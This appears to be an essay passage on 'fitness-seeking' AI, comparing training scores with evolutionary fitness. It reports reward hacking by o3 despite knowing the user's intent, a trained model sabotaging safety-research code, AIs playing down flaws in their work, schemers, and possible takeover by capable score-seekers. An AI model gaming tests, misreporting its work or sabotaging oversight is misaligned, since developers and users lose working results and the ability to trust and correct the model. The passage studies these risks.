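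Understanding a human value helps an AI adopt it, but may not be enough. Today's AI models know what kindness is, but they might not try to be kind, just as our ancestors knew what grandchildren were and didn't try to have as many as possible.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. All three work on AI and are answering people who say their work will destroy the world, so they aren't neutral, but their complaint is reasonable. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues from the size of the human population that the history of human evolution is good news for alignment. If the same history can support both optimism and pessimism, it is better to look at what trained systems do.

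### AI systems that pursue the score

People hardly care about inclusive fitness, and if AI systems turned out like people, they would care about as little about their training scores. But some recent systems seem to care about little except those scores, at least while working on a task.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 did it in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of attempts at a larger and more varied set. METR suggested this might be because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks was what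 the user wanted, and o3 answered no each time.

So o3 could tell what the user wanted and cheated anyway. A person using contraception also knows that sex used to lead to children, but that person ignores the selection criterion, whereas o3 seems to have ignored everything except its own.

Developers can reduce this behaviour. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic reported that the model hard-coded answers 67 per cent less often on average than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. However, the model may still use hacks that the developer didn't look for.

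Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), examined how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing reward hacks and then trained it on real programming tasks where the hacks worked. It learned to use them and also began to misbehave in other situations. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time. When the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Training with the same scores could therefore produce quite different tendencies, depending on how the instructions described the hacking.

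### What counts as fitness-seeking

*Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026), by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen, uses the term in its title for AIs that are motivated to do well under whatever process selects them. Such an AI might want high reward on its current task, or it might want each action to be reinforced, even at the expense of the task as a whole. It might also want developers to choose it for use, whatever reward it gets.

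The difference between the first two motives is easiest to see in the formula for return, the quantity that determines how strongly basic reinforcement learning strengthens the action taken at step t:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one action earns 5 points now and another earns 6 two steps later. A system that aims for the most reward on the whole task takes the 6 points. But if γ is 0.9, the later reward adds only 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 to the return, so a system that aims for the highest return for its present action takes the 5. If the only reward comes at the end of the task and there is no discounting, the two systems behave identically, so we can't tell from behavior on such tasks which one training has produced.

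Mallen compares fitness-seekers with two other kinds of system that could score equally well. The first, a schemer, performs well in training only as a means to its own long-term goal. Scheming takes an extra step of reasoning that training may never require, so it might fade away. The second has a mix of separate motives that together produce high scores. People resemble the second kind, since hunger, lust, pride and love of children used to add up to something close to the pursuit of fitness.

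Wanting the score is a simpler motive, and it applies to every task. A liking for tidy code doesn't help an AI summarise a legal document, but wanting to do well helps with both coding and summarising. One reader doubted that this is much of an advantage because, as with Symons's chess program, knowing that you should do well on a test is a very small part of knowing how. But modern AI models learn a great deal about the world from text before this kind of training starts, so they may already know how to do well.

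In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen says that current AIs routinely write the expected answers into their programs, train on test data and play down problems with their work. He calls this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but thinks it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. He describes his analysis of where it might lead as speculative.

Reward hacking alone doesn't prove that a system wants the score. It might have picked up the habit of hard-coding answers because doing so earned points in training, just as people have a taste for sugar. Mallen doesn't count such habits as fitness-seeking. To help distinguish a habit from wanting the score, developers could change what earns points and tell the model, truthfully, that hard-coded answers now lose them. A model that wants the score should stop at once, because it only has to update its belief about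 what earns points. But a model with a habit may carry on for a while, much as people go on enjoying sweet food after learning that it is bad for them. A model that wants to do what its developers intend would stop too, so the developers would also need cases in which the score and their intentions conflict.

Several obstacles that probably kept people from wanting fitness, such as the long wait for grandchildren, are weaker for an AI. A model working on a programming task may be able to read the test that will score it, and training can reinforce its behavior within hours. Its training text also contains many descriptions of how developers train and score AI models. These differences make the human case a poor guide to how likely a model is to want a high score, though they don't guarantee that it will.

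Fitness-seeking would be a particular problem for value learning. If raters score an AI on how well its advice reflects human values, a system that seeks a high score will give advice they approve of and be careful only where someone might check. Elena's assistant could sound considerate for years while neglecting anything she was unlikely to notice. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in some ways, because many of them seek only small, short-term things that people could easily provide. But Mallen thinks extremely capable ones would be dangerous, since taking control might become the most reliable way to secure even a small reward.

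### Stand-ins, the score and the intended goal

Suppose developers train a system to write payroll software, and one of their tests would wrongly pass a program that underpays some staff. How the system responds to the faulty test depends on the goals it learned in training.

| What the system wants | Closest human case | What it does about the faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins, such as neat code or finished tasks | Someone who wants food, friends and children | Follows its habits, which may or may not lead it to fix the program |
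| The score | Someone who wants only descendants | Submits the broken program if that is easier |
| The intended goal, which is correct pay | None | Fixes the program and reports the test |

A real system might want all three to some degree. The last row has no human case because evolution had no purpose apart from its selection criterion. Developers do have a purpose, and the score is their imperfect measure of it. An AI can therefore go wrong by wanting something unrelated to the score, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, or by wanting the score itself rather than what developers meant it to measure.

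A proxy can also be better than the criterion it stands in for. People who love an adopted child, or return a wallet when nobody is watching, are acting on drives that evolved because they raised fitness. Few of us wish they would calculate their fitness first. Similarly, if a model learned to report faults because honest reports usually earned points in training, its developers should hope it keeps reporting them even when doing so loses it points.
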